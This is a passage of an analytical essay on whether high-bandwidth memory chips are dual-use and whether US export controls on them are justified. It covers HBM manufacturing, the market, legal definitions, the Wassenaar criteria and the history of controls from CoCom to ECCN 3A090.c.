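# Are memory chips dual-use? The case for and against controlling high-bandwidth memory in AI export rules

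## What are memory chips, logic chips and export controls?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside a processor so that data can move between the two very fast. All the leading processors for training and running large AI models use it. In December 2024 the United States restricted its export to China through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS justified the restriction largely on military grounds. It argued that HBM provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models and supercomputers need, and that these can serve armed forces and intelligence services, help non-experts develop weapons of mass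 destruction, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

A memory chip stores data and does not calculate, aim or fire anything. The military case for controlling it therefore depends on four conditions, all of which must be true. First, AI computing must matter to armed forces. Second, HBM must matter enough to AI computing that a country with less of it would have noticeably weaker systems. Third, the importance of the finished chip must extend to the memory inside it, which is far from obvious, since a missile's importance does not automatically extend to each of its bolts. Fourth, the control must be able to keep HBM from those it is meant to restrict.

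### Logic chips and memory chips

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries a very large number of transistors, which are electrical switches. Engineers call the bare piece of silicon a die, and a package may hold one die or many.

A logic chip uses its transistors to compute. Logic chips include the central processor (CPU) in a laptop, graphics processors (GPUs) and the AI accelerators used in data centres. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) describe how accelerator designers give up the versatility of a CPU and fill the chip with simple units that mostly multiply and add, because multiplying large grids of numbers is most of the computation in training and running an AI model.

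A memory chip holds the numbers that the logic chip works on. The fastest kind, SRAM (static random-access memory), is very expensive because it sits on the logic die itself. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* puts its cost per byte at more than 100 times that of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of nearly all computers. DRAM keeps each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the data vanishes when the power goes off. NAND flash traps charge for years without power. It is slower and cheaper than DRAM, and phones and solid-state drives use it for storage. DRAM and NAND flash together make up 99% of memory-chip revenue, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026).

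HBM is a type of DRAM that stores bits in the same way as the DRAM in a laptop but is arranged differently. Ordinary DRAM sits in its own packages on a circuit board and connects to the processor through fairly narrow channels, while HBM sits next to the processor and has a connection many times wider. Patel and colleagues point out that this width gives HBM more bandwidth per package than any other form of memory, even at mediocre signalling speeds. Bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from or write to memory each second, and it matters because a processor cannot compute while it waits for data.

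### How makers build a stack

HBM production starts on the same kind of wafer as ordinary DRAM, a silicon disc on which a factory makes many dies at once. The maker etches thousands of microscopic holes into each die and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which SK Hynix, the South Korean company that produced the first HBM, defines as vertical connections passing completely through a die or wafer. The vias will carry power and data between the dies in the stack, but they also take up room. Patel and colleagues find that a die of SK Hynix's DDR4, an ordinary type of DRAM, packs 85% more bits into each square millimetre than a die of its HBM3.

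The maker then thins the wafer by bonding it to a temporary carrier and grinding away its back until the ends of the copper vias show. Each DRAM die in the stack is thinner than most human hairs, at roughly 30 to 50 micrometres according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). Silicon this thin warps and breaks easily. The maker also adds tiny metal bumps to both faces of the wafer so that each die can connect to the ones above and below it. Only the top die can do without vias, because it has no die above it to supply.

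At the bottom of the stack is a base die, a logic die that passes signals between the memory above it and the processor beside it. The maker bonds eight or twelve DRAM dies on top, aligning them to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, has more than 20,000 vias, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of SK hynix's talk at a chip-design conference. Versions with sixteen DRAM dies were then going through qualification.

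Each added layer requires another bond, and one failed bond can ruin the whole stack. If each bond independently succeeds with probability *p*, a stack with *n* bonds is intact with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, that is about 92% for eight bonds and 89% for twelve. Patel and colleagues use this model but add that real stacks do worse than it predicts as they get taller, because small flaws that are harmless in one layer accumulate over many.

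The maker then tests the stack as a unit before it is packaged with a processor, because an undetected faulty stack would waste expensive space in the package.

Another company usually assembles that package. A firm such as TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, places several stacks and a processor side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. The wiring has to be fine because a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needs over a thousand wires to the processor. Short wires save time and energy, so the stacks sit right beside the processor's edges. Only two of the four edges are available, because the other two carry connections to the outside, so manufacturers fit in more memory by stacking chips vertically. The result is a co-packaged chip, a single package that holds both a logic chip and HBM.

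### Why HBM is a product of its own

The memory maker and the processor designer need not be the same firm, and usually they are not. Leading logic dies and DRAM come from different production lines. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, treats logic wafers, advanced packaging and HBM as three separate inputs, all in tight supply since 2023. Customers can buy the memory on its own. Amazon, which designs its own AI chips, lowers its costs by buying HBM directly instead of through its design partners.

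HBM is also exported on its own. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the investment bank Bernstein estimated HBM revenue from South Korea's export statistics by region, which show that 22% of the country's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary in favour of tighter restrictions, notes that the United States can target HBM only because factories make it separately from the processor and join the two later. But a stack already inside a package crosses the border as part of a processor. A rule on loose stacks is therefore different from one on finished chips, even though the memory is the same.

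The distinction between memory and logic is also not strict. The base die in an HBM stack is logic, and SK Hynix now uses TSMC's logic process for it in HBM4, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* (2026). HBM still counts as memory because the stack as a whole stores data, while the processor does the model's arithmetic.

### The makers, and what memory costs

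Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Together they account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. The table shows their shares of revenue. The HBM columns come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The last column covers all DRAM and uses later Counterpoint figures, reported in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

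| Maker | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 50% | 29% |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | not listed | not listed | 9% |

Samsung has gained quickly, and it may already lead. Bernstein estimates that Samsung had $8.7 billion of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권. Samsung made a more modest claim on its October earnings call, saying that its share of HBM appeared to have caught up with its share of DRAM (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*). That would be about 38%, so SK Hynix would still lead with around 44% if Micron kept its 18%. Counterpoint expects Samsung to take first place in 2027. The ranking matters less for export controls than the fact that nearly all the supply comes from companies based in the United States and one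 of its allies. The Chinese firm CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) has a real share of the DRAM market and has begun to make older generations of HBM, but it does not yet appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures.

Memory is the largest single cost in making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, when packaging accounted for 15% and logic dies for 13%. The estimates are based on financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Memory's share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every component's cost were at the extreme end of its estimated range. The figures cover only the accelerator, not networking, host CPUs, cooling or the data centre around it.

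The proportion may have changed since then. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) describes a dip in HBM prices in 2026 and forecasts a sharp rise in 2027. A high price is also not evidence of military value. Part of it reflects a shortage in a market with three suppliers, and Samsung has already sold its entire HBM output for 2027.

### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the State Department handles weapons, and BIS handles most other sensitive goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Many of the goods BIS controls are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or other security-related uses, though the exact wording differs between laws.

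The main document is the Commerce Control List, in which BIS describes controlled items by their technical characteristics. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for advanced computing chips is ECCN 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Its paragraphs a and b cover processors, and paragraph c covers HBM. Many other entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states, including South Korea and the United States but not China, agree on a common list of dual-use items that each applies under its own law.

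A chip exporter first has to determine whether the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and certain goods made abroad. It describes these items as "subject to the EAR", but states explicitly that this does not mean they need a licence.

The exporter then compares the chip's specifications with the list. A chip that fits no entry is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence, except to embargoed countries or to certain buyers and uses. If the chip fits an entry, whether it needs a licence depends on which BIS country group the destination is in. The most important group here is D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China.

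If a product's entry and destination together trigger a licence requirement, the exporter must apply to BIS unless a written exception covers the sale. Officials then judge the application under a licence review policy, which may favour approval, call for a case-by-case decision, or start from a presumption of denial. Two products with the same licence requirement can therefore have very different chances of approval, and "control" can mean anything from paperwork to a near-ban.

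These rules are fairly simple to apply to a chip made in Idaho, but it is harder to say why they should apply to a memory stack made in South Korea. BIS has two main ways to control goods made abroad. The first depends on how much of a foreign product's value comes from controlled American parts. The product is subject to the EAR if that share is above 25% for most destinations, or above 10% for a few under the strictest controls. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough.

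The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which is based on the tools used to make an item. A foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or relies on a major piece of equipment that is. A memory stack that contains no American parts and never enters the United States could still be covered because a machine built on American technology etched its vias.

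There are several such rules, and none covers everything made with American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes each one for a particular combination of items, destinations, buyers or uses. When it consolidated the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) made clear that meeting a rule's terms only brings an item within the scope of the export regulations. The same list entries, country groups and review policies that apply to American products then determine whether the sale needs a licence and how officials will judge the application. The United States can therefore require a South Korean company to get a licence before it sells a Korean-made stack to a customer in China.

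## What does "dual-use" mean in law, and what else must be shown?

BIS can regulate a memory stack made entirely in South Korea, so any real limit on its power must come from the reasons for which it may act. Being dual-use does little to establish in law that an item should be controlled, though officials and commentators often give it as the reason. Almost everything useful is dual-use, and governments apply other, stricter tests to decide which goods need a licence.

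### What the definitions take in

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the US rules on dual-use goods, defines an item as dual-use if it has "civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications" (50 U.S.C. § 4801). The item needs a civilian use and at least one of the others. A fingerprint scanner that both banks and police forces buy would qualify even if no army wanted it.

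The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes", along with anything that could help someone make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. Police use alone does not make an item dual-use. The EU deals with repression separately, through a category of cyber-surveillance items, which are dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people. Authorities can require a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

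China's definition is broader in another way. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), in force since December 2024, defines dual-use items as goods, technologies and services that have civilian uses and also either have military uses or "contribute to the enhancement of military potential". A steel mill, for example, has no military use of its own but adds to what a country could build in a war. The regulation implements the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). In China Daily's English text of that law, a dual-use item may be useful "either for civil purposes or for military purposes". Read literally, that would make a purely civilian good dual-use, but the wording is probably a quirk of translation, since the later regulation requires a military use or contribution as well as a civilian use.

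American law also uses the phrase "military potential", but Congress put it in the test for restricting an item, not in the definition of "dual-use", and added the word "significant".

None of the three definitions sets a threshold for performance, quantity or military importance. A laptop is dual-use because officers write orders on laptops, and a lorry is dual-use because armies move food and ammunition by road. Diesel, boots and concrete also qualify. The definitions exclude only goods with no civilian use, such as torpedoes, and goods that no soldier (or, in the United States, no police officer) has any use for. Memory chips qualify as easily as laptops do, if only because every army laptop contains some.

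Governments therefore list the dual-use items they control. In the EU, exporters need authorisation for the items in Annex I of the regulation, which draws on internationally agreed controls, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*. China's commerce ministry also publishes a list, and it can put temporary controls on unlisted goods for up to two years at a time and extend them twice. A laptop that appears on neither list is still dual-use under EU and Chinese law, but its maker can normally export it without authorisation.

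### Purely civilian goods

In the United States, an item does not have to be dual-use for BIS to control its export. According to *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (15 CFR 730.3), people often use "dual use" to describe what the regulations cover, but BIS's jurisdiction extends to "purely civilian items" and to some purely military ones that the State Department leaves to it. The section's definition of "dual use" omits law enforcement, which the statute's definition includes. This difference does not affect BIS's jurisdiction, because neither definition sets the limits of that jurisdiction. Congress told the President to control "items", and an item is any commodity, software or technology.

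An item can fall under US export jurisdiction without needing a licence, but the United States does restrict some civilian goods. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, lists "luxury goods" among the exports to Russia and Belarus that BIS controls in his testimony to Congress, *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* (2023). The government did not have to show that these goods, such as expensive watches, would strengthen the Russian army.

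Dual-use status is thus neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a US export control. Showing that memory chips are dual-use adds very little to the case for controlling them.

### The tests Congress set

Congress stated the policy behind the controls in section 4811 of the same title of the U.S. Code. It gave two grounds for restricting an item. For either one, officials must first fully consider the effect on the US economy, and they may use controls "only to the extent necessary".

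The military-contribution test is the more demanding ground. It covers items that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", or of a group of countries, where the result would be detrimental to US national security. The item must add significantly to what the other country's forces could do. Laptops fail this requirement because one more shipment would barely change what an army could do. The addition must also harm the United States, so a jet engine that transforms an ally's air force would not meet the test. Congress defined fourteen terms for the Act, but "significant" and "military potential" are not among them, which leaves officials a good deal of room to interpret both.

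Under the foreign-policy ground, the United States may restrict an item if that is necessary "to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet its declared international obligations. This ground does not mention armed forces, and Congress counts the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy as part of foreign policy. Controls on luxury goods for Russia fit here. So do controls on instruments of torture, which Wolf notes the United States imposes without waiting for other countries. A control with a weak military case might still be lawful on this ground, but its defenders would need a foreign-policy argument. BIS defended the HBM rule mainly on military grounds, so the military-contribution test matters most for memory.

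In Section 4811, Congress also gave directions on how to use these powers. It observed that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at keeping them from buyers, and said the United States should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific security and foreign-policy interests. This discourages such controls but does not forbid them. Congress called multilateral controls the most effective kind and told the government to seek their adoption abroad. It also said controls should focus on "core technologies" and other items that could pose a serious security threat.

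Congress treated American leadership in science and manufacturing in the economic direction as itself a matter of national security, and required officials to keep evaluating how controls affect it. Wolf describes how a control can backfire. A foreign competitor makes the sale that the American firm cannot, spends the income on research and may eventually overtake it. Uncertainty about future rules also does damage, because foreign customers start designing their products without American parts and equipment. Evaluating controls takes staff, but in 2023 Wolf told Congress that BIS did not have the resources to evaluate properly whether any of its controls worked.

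The section ends by requiring officials to use the Act's authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" it lists. Hardly any single rule could meet that requirement if it is taken literally, since the objectives range from stopping the spread of weapons to helping NATO forces operate together. A more workable interpretation is that officials cannot rely on the military-contribution test while ignoring what Congress said about allies, availability and cost.

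Section 4817 of the U.S. Code provides a separate route for new technologies. It directs the President to set up a standing process for identifying emerging or foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security". Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, sets out the three factors that officials must consider: how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread. Cremean applies them to AI hardware and finds limited benefits at best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Emerging Technology Division does the assessments, which also cover a technology's maturity and supply chain. "Essential" sounds stricter than "significant", but it describes the technology's importance to American security, not what a foreign army would gain from one export.

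An exporter who thinks BIS has misapplied these requirements has little recourse. Congress exempted functions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including sections 701 to 706, which companies normally use to challenge agency decisions in court. The 1979 export statute had a similar exemption, according to a National Academies Press volume, and Cremean expects courts to uphold the agency's decisions. Officials also review and approve the detailed criteria for adding items to the control list and removing them, under section 4814 of the U.S. Code (*Administration of export controls*). The military-contribution test is therefore better understood as a standard for judging whether a control is justified than as a rule an exporter could enforce in court.

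### The Wassenaar criteria

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement have a more specific standard, which appears in its *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). The dual-use goods they control should be "major or key elements" for a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. A footnote connects "military capabilities" to the Munitions List, the states' common list of weapons and military equipment. This standard is much narrower than "military potential" because an item must be important to something on that list, and contributing to general industrial strength is not enough.

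Once an item meets that description, the states are to evaluate it against four further criteria:

- whether buyers can get it from countries outside the Arrangement;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it;
- whether another control regime already covers it, in which case Wassenaar should normally leave it alone.

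The states did not say how much weight each of the four criteria carries, or what counts as failing one. They could list a good that is widely available elsewhere, provided they had considered that availability. The criterion about specifications excludes a lot, because an exporter has to be able to tell from a product's data sheet whether it needs a licence. A description such as "useful for weapons design" does not allow that.

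The Arrangement also has a Sensitive List with stricter criteria. Items on it must be key elements "directly related to" advanced conventional military capabilities, whose spread would significantly undermine the Arrangement's objectives. The states added a note: "General commercially applied materials or components should not be included." This would keep ordinary bearings, cables and laptop memory off the Sensitive List. The note does not apply to the basic list, so a component can be controlled there even if it is widely used commercially. A Very Sensitive List, above both, covers items essential to the most advanced capabilities.

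These criteria do not bind the United States when it acts alone, but they are still useful for judging an American control because they spell out several things that the military-contribution test leaves to officials' judgement. They also represent the view of many governments.

### A milling machine under each test

The differences are easier to see with an item unrelated to chips, such as a five-axis milling machine. This computer-controlled tool can tilt the cutter or the workpiece as well as slide it, so it can carve complicated curved shapes from metal. One factory might use it to make car moulds and another to make missile parts.

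It is dual-use under all three definitions. So is the old lathe in a school workshop.

Under the military-contribution test, the answer depends on the buyer. If a country's arms makers already own hundreds of comparable machines, one more adds very little. If they have none accurate enough to cut the blades for a jet engine, a dozen might determine whether the country can build the engine at all. The harm to the United States also varies with the destination, and foreign availability affects how much a ban could achieve. If a firm in a country outside the control sells an equally good machine, an American ban mostly shifts the sale to that firm.

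Controls imposed on foreign-policy grounds do not require this analysis. The United States could ban sales of every kind of machine tool to a government that had invaded its neighbour, and would not have to work out which tools were likely to be used to make weapons.

The Wassenaar states would ask whether the machine is a major or key element in making something on the Munitions List, which is plausible for a very accurate machine but not for the school lathe. Governments can specify the machine by its number of axes and its positioning accuracy in micrometres, which anyone can measure. Effective control also looks feasible, because a machine weighing several tonnes is hard to smuggle and its owner will probably want the maker's engineers to service it. If the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear-related goods, already covered the same machine, Wassenaar would normally leave it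 off its own list. Only the most accurate models could qualify for the Sensitive List. The note about commercial goods would not exclude the machine itself, which is neither a material nor a component, but it would exclude a standard bearing inside it. It is harder to say whether a more specialised component counts as important because the machine around it is, and the case for controlling HBM depends on the answer.

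No list would include the school lathe, but it could still need a licence. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an unlisted item needs one if authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo. Military end-use includes the use of production equipment to make or maintain arms, so a lathe bound for a shell factory in an embargoed country can be controlled even though its specifications are unremarkable. The Wassenaar states have agreed on a similar rule.

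### The older reading and the strategic reading

A rule of this kind works only if someone knows what the buyer will do with the lathe. The two main views of what export controls are for differ on whether governments can know that and whether it is the right thing to ask.

On the older reading, a control should keep a particular item out of identifiable weapons. Such controls, which Wolf calls "classical", mostly apply whatever the destination and cover goods with a fairly direct connection to weapons of mass destruction or conventional arms. This reading is older than its present rival but still fairly recent. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which restricted technology for the Soviet bloc as such. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom with a different mandate. Under its founding document, it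 "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

The older reading is attractive because officials can check whether an item meets it. They can establish whether a machine of a given accuracy can make missile parts, and an ally, an exporter or a sceptical member of Congress can examine the evidence. If the purpose of controls is to limit general military power, it is hard to say what is exempt. Steel, grain and engineering degrees all contribute to military power, and if they all count, the word "significant" excludes nothing. Allied governments are also more likely to cooperate on controls aimed at weapons. Until 2022, most of them had little legal authority to control anything beyond the regimes' lists, and they usually refused a licence only when the end use was clearly for weapons or armed forces.

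History gives some support to this caution. Drawing lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that control regimes tend to expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. Requiring a link to identifiable weapons is one way to stop a list from growing. But they also find that CoCom did not prevent the Soviet Union from getting key technologies. This is awkward for both readings, since technologies on a short list can leak too.

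The strategic reading focuses on technologies that strengthen a rival's forces generally, even if no one can name a specific weapon that would use them. The fullest statement of this reading is *COCOM's daughter?* (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022), which calls for a new regime of "techno-democracies" alongside the existing ones. Emily Weinstein was then a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The new regime would address problems outside the existing regimes' mandates, including China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies and military-civil fusion, by which China and Russia use commercial technology from the West to build up their defence industries. The existing regimes also decide by consensus, so Russia can block new listings in the three of the four that it belongs to.

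Their proposal rests partly on the claim that a buyer's promise of civilian use is weak evidence when the buyer's government deliberately moves technology from civilian firms to its armed forces. Coonen (2023), a former Pentagon export-control official, told a House committee that the United States cannot verify the final use of technology sent to China, "unlike with every other trading partner". A general-purpose technology also becomes recognisably military only late in its development, when someone builds it into a weapon, and by then the supplier can no longer control it. So in October 2022 BIS restricted China's access to advanced computing and chipmaking items. Wolf describes these as essentially commercial goods, several stages further back in the supply chain than the usual targets of export controls. BIS still gave military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights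 abuses as its reasons, but it was looking for a military contribution much earlier in the chain.

The Act's wording gives this view considerable support. Congress wrote of military "potential" rather than "weapons", and it listed preserving America's "qualitative military superiority" among the purposes of controls. The US Department of Commerce's *The Decisive Decade* (2024) went further and described economic security as critical to national security.

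The strategic reading is weakest at that last step, because almost any protection for a domestic industry could pass as economic security. Wolf and Weinstein acknowledge this danger, saying that the new regime must not become a tool of protectionism and that drawing the line will be difficult, "but is doable if the new regime's mandate is clear". Their proposed mandate covers China's pursuit of economic dominance where it has become, or could become, a national security threat. But they list the difference between a security control and trade protection among the questions that still need study. They come closer to a usable limit when they ask which "chokepoint" or "enabling" technologies are necessary for emerging capabilities of security concern and are not widely available outside the allied countries. A control confined to such technologies would exclude steel and grain and give "significant"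 a testable meaning.

The law does not fully support either reading. The Wassenaar criteria, with their footnote about the Munitions List, favour the older one. The military-contribution test can accommodate the strategic one, provided that officials take "significant" and the directions about foreign availability seriously. The choice of reading affects what supporters of memory controls must prove. Under the older reading, they must trace HBM, or the processors that contain it, to identifiable weapons or military programmes. Under the strategic reading, they need only show that a shortage of HBM would hold back computing on which a rival's military power broadly depends, and that the rival could not readily make up the shortage elsewhere.

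## How have control lists treated memory chips?

In 1991 the United States and its allies agreed to remove all DRAM chips from the list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of one kind of DRAM, high-bandwidth memory, to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The legal test had hardly changed, since Congress had already put the phrase "significant contribution to the military potential" in its 1979 export statute. But the memory and the buyer were different, and so was how far back along the supply chain officials would look for a military contribution.

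### The Cold War list

By 1991 CoCom had 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. After a 16-month review, they halved their list of controlled goods, which they had already cut by a third the year before. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets* lists all DRAM chips among the goods they released, along with Boeing 747s, most 32-bit microprocessors and machines for making circuits with features of 1.5 micrometres. They kept controls on some 32-bit microprocessors, so they apparently considered some logic chips more sensitive than any DRAM.

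CoCom kept its deliberations confidential, and the White House gave no separate reason for releasing memory. Its press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, attributed the whole overhaul to a "changing strategic situation" and to the rapid spread of some technologies, which was making the old lists obsolete. The spread of technology is the more likely reason for DRAM. Companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe were mass-producing it for ordinary computers, so a buyer turned away by one seller could try many others. But relations with Moscow were also improving, and Fitzwater did not separate the two causes in his statement.

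For goods still on the list, the United States would continue to presume approval for sales to genuine civilian buyers for civilian purposes, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). A Chinese company that applies for HBM today faces a presumption of denial, whatever it plans to do with the memory.

The ordinary American procedure for removing goods from the control list worked badly in those years. Officials could remove a product if they found that foreign buyers had other sources for it. A subpanel on computer technology set up by the National Academies called this procedure "seriously flawed" and suggested "sunset" provisions, under which controls on some hardware and software would lapse after a number of years unless a government agency appealed. Without such provisions, a product could stay on the list long after it had become a commodity.

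### Memory with military traits

The American control list followed CoCom's. In May 1994, officials amended its entry for integrated circuits, then numbered 3A01, to match changes in CoCom's Industrial List, according to the Federal Register (1994). CoCom had disbanded a few weeks earlier. The Wassenaar states later adopted much of CoCom's list, and the American entry is now numbered ECCN 3A001.

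In the 2001 text of the *Export Administration Regulations*, this entry covers memory that can survive radiation few civilian buyers encounter. A chip of any type qualifies if its maker designed or rated it to withstand a total dose of 5,000 grays, roughly a thousand times the dose that would kill a person. It also qualifies if it can withstand radiation arriving at 5 million grays per second before its data or operation is disrupted, a tolerance that matters mainly near a nuclear explosion.

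The entry also covers certain types of chip that work above 125 °C, below −55 °C, or across the whole range between. The memory types included are SRAM, flash and EEPROM (which keeps small amounts of data without power). These temperature limits don't cover DRAM, though a radiation-hardened DRAM would still fall under the radiation limits.

Satellites, missiles and military aircraft need chips like these, but so do a few civilian customers, such as commercial satellite operators, which makes the chips dual-use in the ordinary sense. The entry fits the older reading of export controls well because it has a plausible connection to identifiable military equipment and an exporter can check a chip against it using the data sheet. Commodity DRAM falls outside the entry, and so does HBM, because its makers design it for cooled servers in data centres.

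### From chips to chip factories

In October 2022 BIS began to restrict supplies to the factories that make memory chips, while leaving the chips themselves on sale. A company needed a licence to send machines, parts or other items under US jurisdiction to a plant in China if it knew the plant would use them to develop or produce "advanced-node" chips. BIS also limited the help that Americans could give such plants.

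BIS counted a memory factory as advanced if it made NAND flash with at least 128 layers of memory cells or DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's repeating pattern. For logic chips, the main threshold was the 16/14-nanometre generation of manufacturing.

These rules fit the strategic reading of export controls. A 128-layer flash chip stores photographs on a phone, and the military has no particular need for it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security later summarized the 2022 rule, it attributed the danger to advanced computing chips and the ability to produce them, and gave no separate military reason for restricting flash. Under the rules, a Chinese company could not freely buy American tools for making advanced DRAM, but it could still buy the finished DRAM, including HBM, from South Korea.

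A year later, in October 2023, BIS started to use HBM as a sign of what a processor was for, warning chip factories that a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was very likely to need a licence. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) tightened this. Factories must now presume that a logic chip made on an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. A trusted packaging company can rebut the presumption by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for chips without HBM.

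BIS also had to rewrite its definition of advanced DRAM twice within about six weeks. A DRAM chip now counts as advanced if it meets any one of the criteria in the last row.

| Date of rule | Cell area | Memory density | Other criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | none | none | half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| December 2024 | under 0.0019 µm² | over 0.288 Gb/mm² | none |
| January 2025 | under 0.0026 µm² | over 0.20 Gb/mm² | more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

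Half-pitch had turned out to be a poor measure because a factory could fit more bits into each square millimetre, by using a more compact cell or stacking dies, without reaching the 18-nanometre threshold. HBM gets much of its capacity per square millimetre from stacking, so the old definition could miss it altogether. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore switched to the area of one memory cell and the number of bits per square millimetre of package. Under the second measure, a stack of eight dies has roughly eight times the density of a single die, because all eight share one footprint.

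The numbers in the December definition came from an industry roadmap and were too strict. In the standard DRAM layout, a cell takes up six times the square of the half-pitch, which at 18 nanometres is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 µm². But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that DRAM sold as 18-nanometre has cells of up to about 0.0026 µm², which would imply a half-pitch of nearly 21 nanometres in the ideal layout. The December definition therefore missed some factories that BIS had meant to cover, and the January revision brought them in. BIS also added the count of vias, which identifies dies meant for HBM fairly directly, since ordinary DRAM dies usually have none.

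None of these definitions restricts the sale of a DRAM chip. They determine which factories need a licence to obtain equipment and other supplies.

BIS also listed some machines that etch and expose the vias in HBM. The December rule covers etching machines that can quickly and evenly make via holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

The more important change in December 2024 was a restriction on the finished memory. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places it first among eight major actions in that month's rules and describes it as an expansion of country-wide controls on chips. For the first time since the October 2022 rules, BIS restricted a memory product that Chinese companies wanted to buy, as well as the tools for making one.

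### What ECCN 3A090.c covers

Paragraph c of ECCN 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The measure is a simple division:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the package or stack (mm²)

The entry does not require memory to follow the industry's official HBM standard. If a Chinese or Korean company designed a stack with its own wiring layout, the entry would still cover it if it were DRAM with a high enough density. Having logic for control and signalling in the base die does not exempt a stack.

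BIS based its limit on bandwidth per unit area (density) because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to avoid. If the limit were 500 GB/s per stack, a maker could replace one 800 GB/s stack with two 400 GB/s stacks, each half the size, and the buyer would get the same total bandwidth from the same area. Halving both bandwidth and area leaves density unchanged, so the smaller stacks would still need a licence under a density limit.

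An exporter calculates a stack's density by dividing its bandwidth by its area. The bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. A typical stack of HBM2, the generation introduced in 2016, has 1,024 data wires that each carry 2 gigabits per second, so its bandwidth is 1,024 × 2 ÷ 8 = 256 GB/s. It measures about 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or 92 mm², so its density is 256 ÷ 92, or about 2.8 GB/s per mm².

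The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of memory, using common speeds and approximate package sizes. GDDR7 is the memory on gaming graphics cards, and DDR5 is the ordinary memory in recent PCs and servers.

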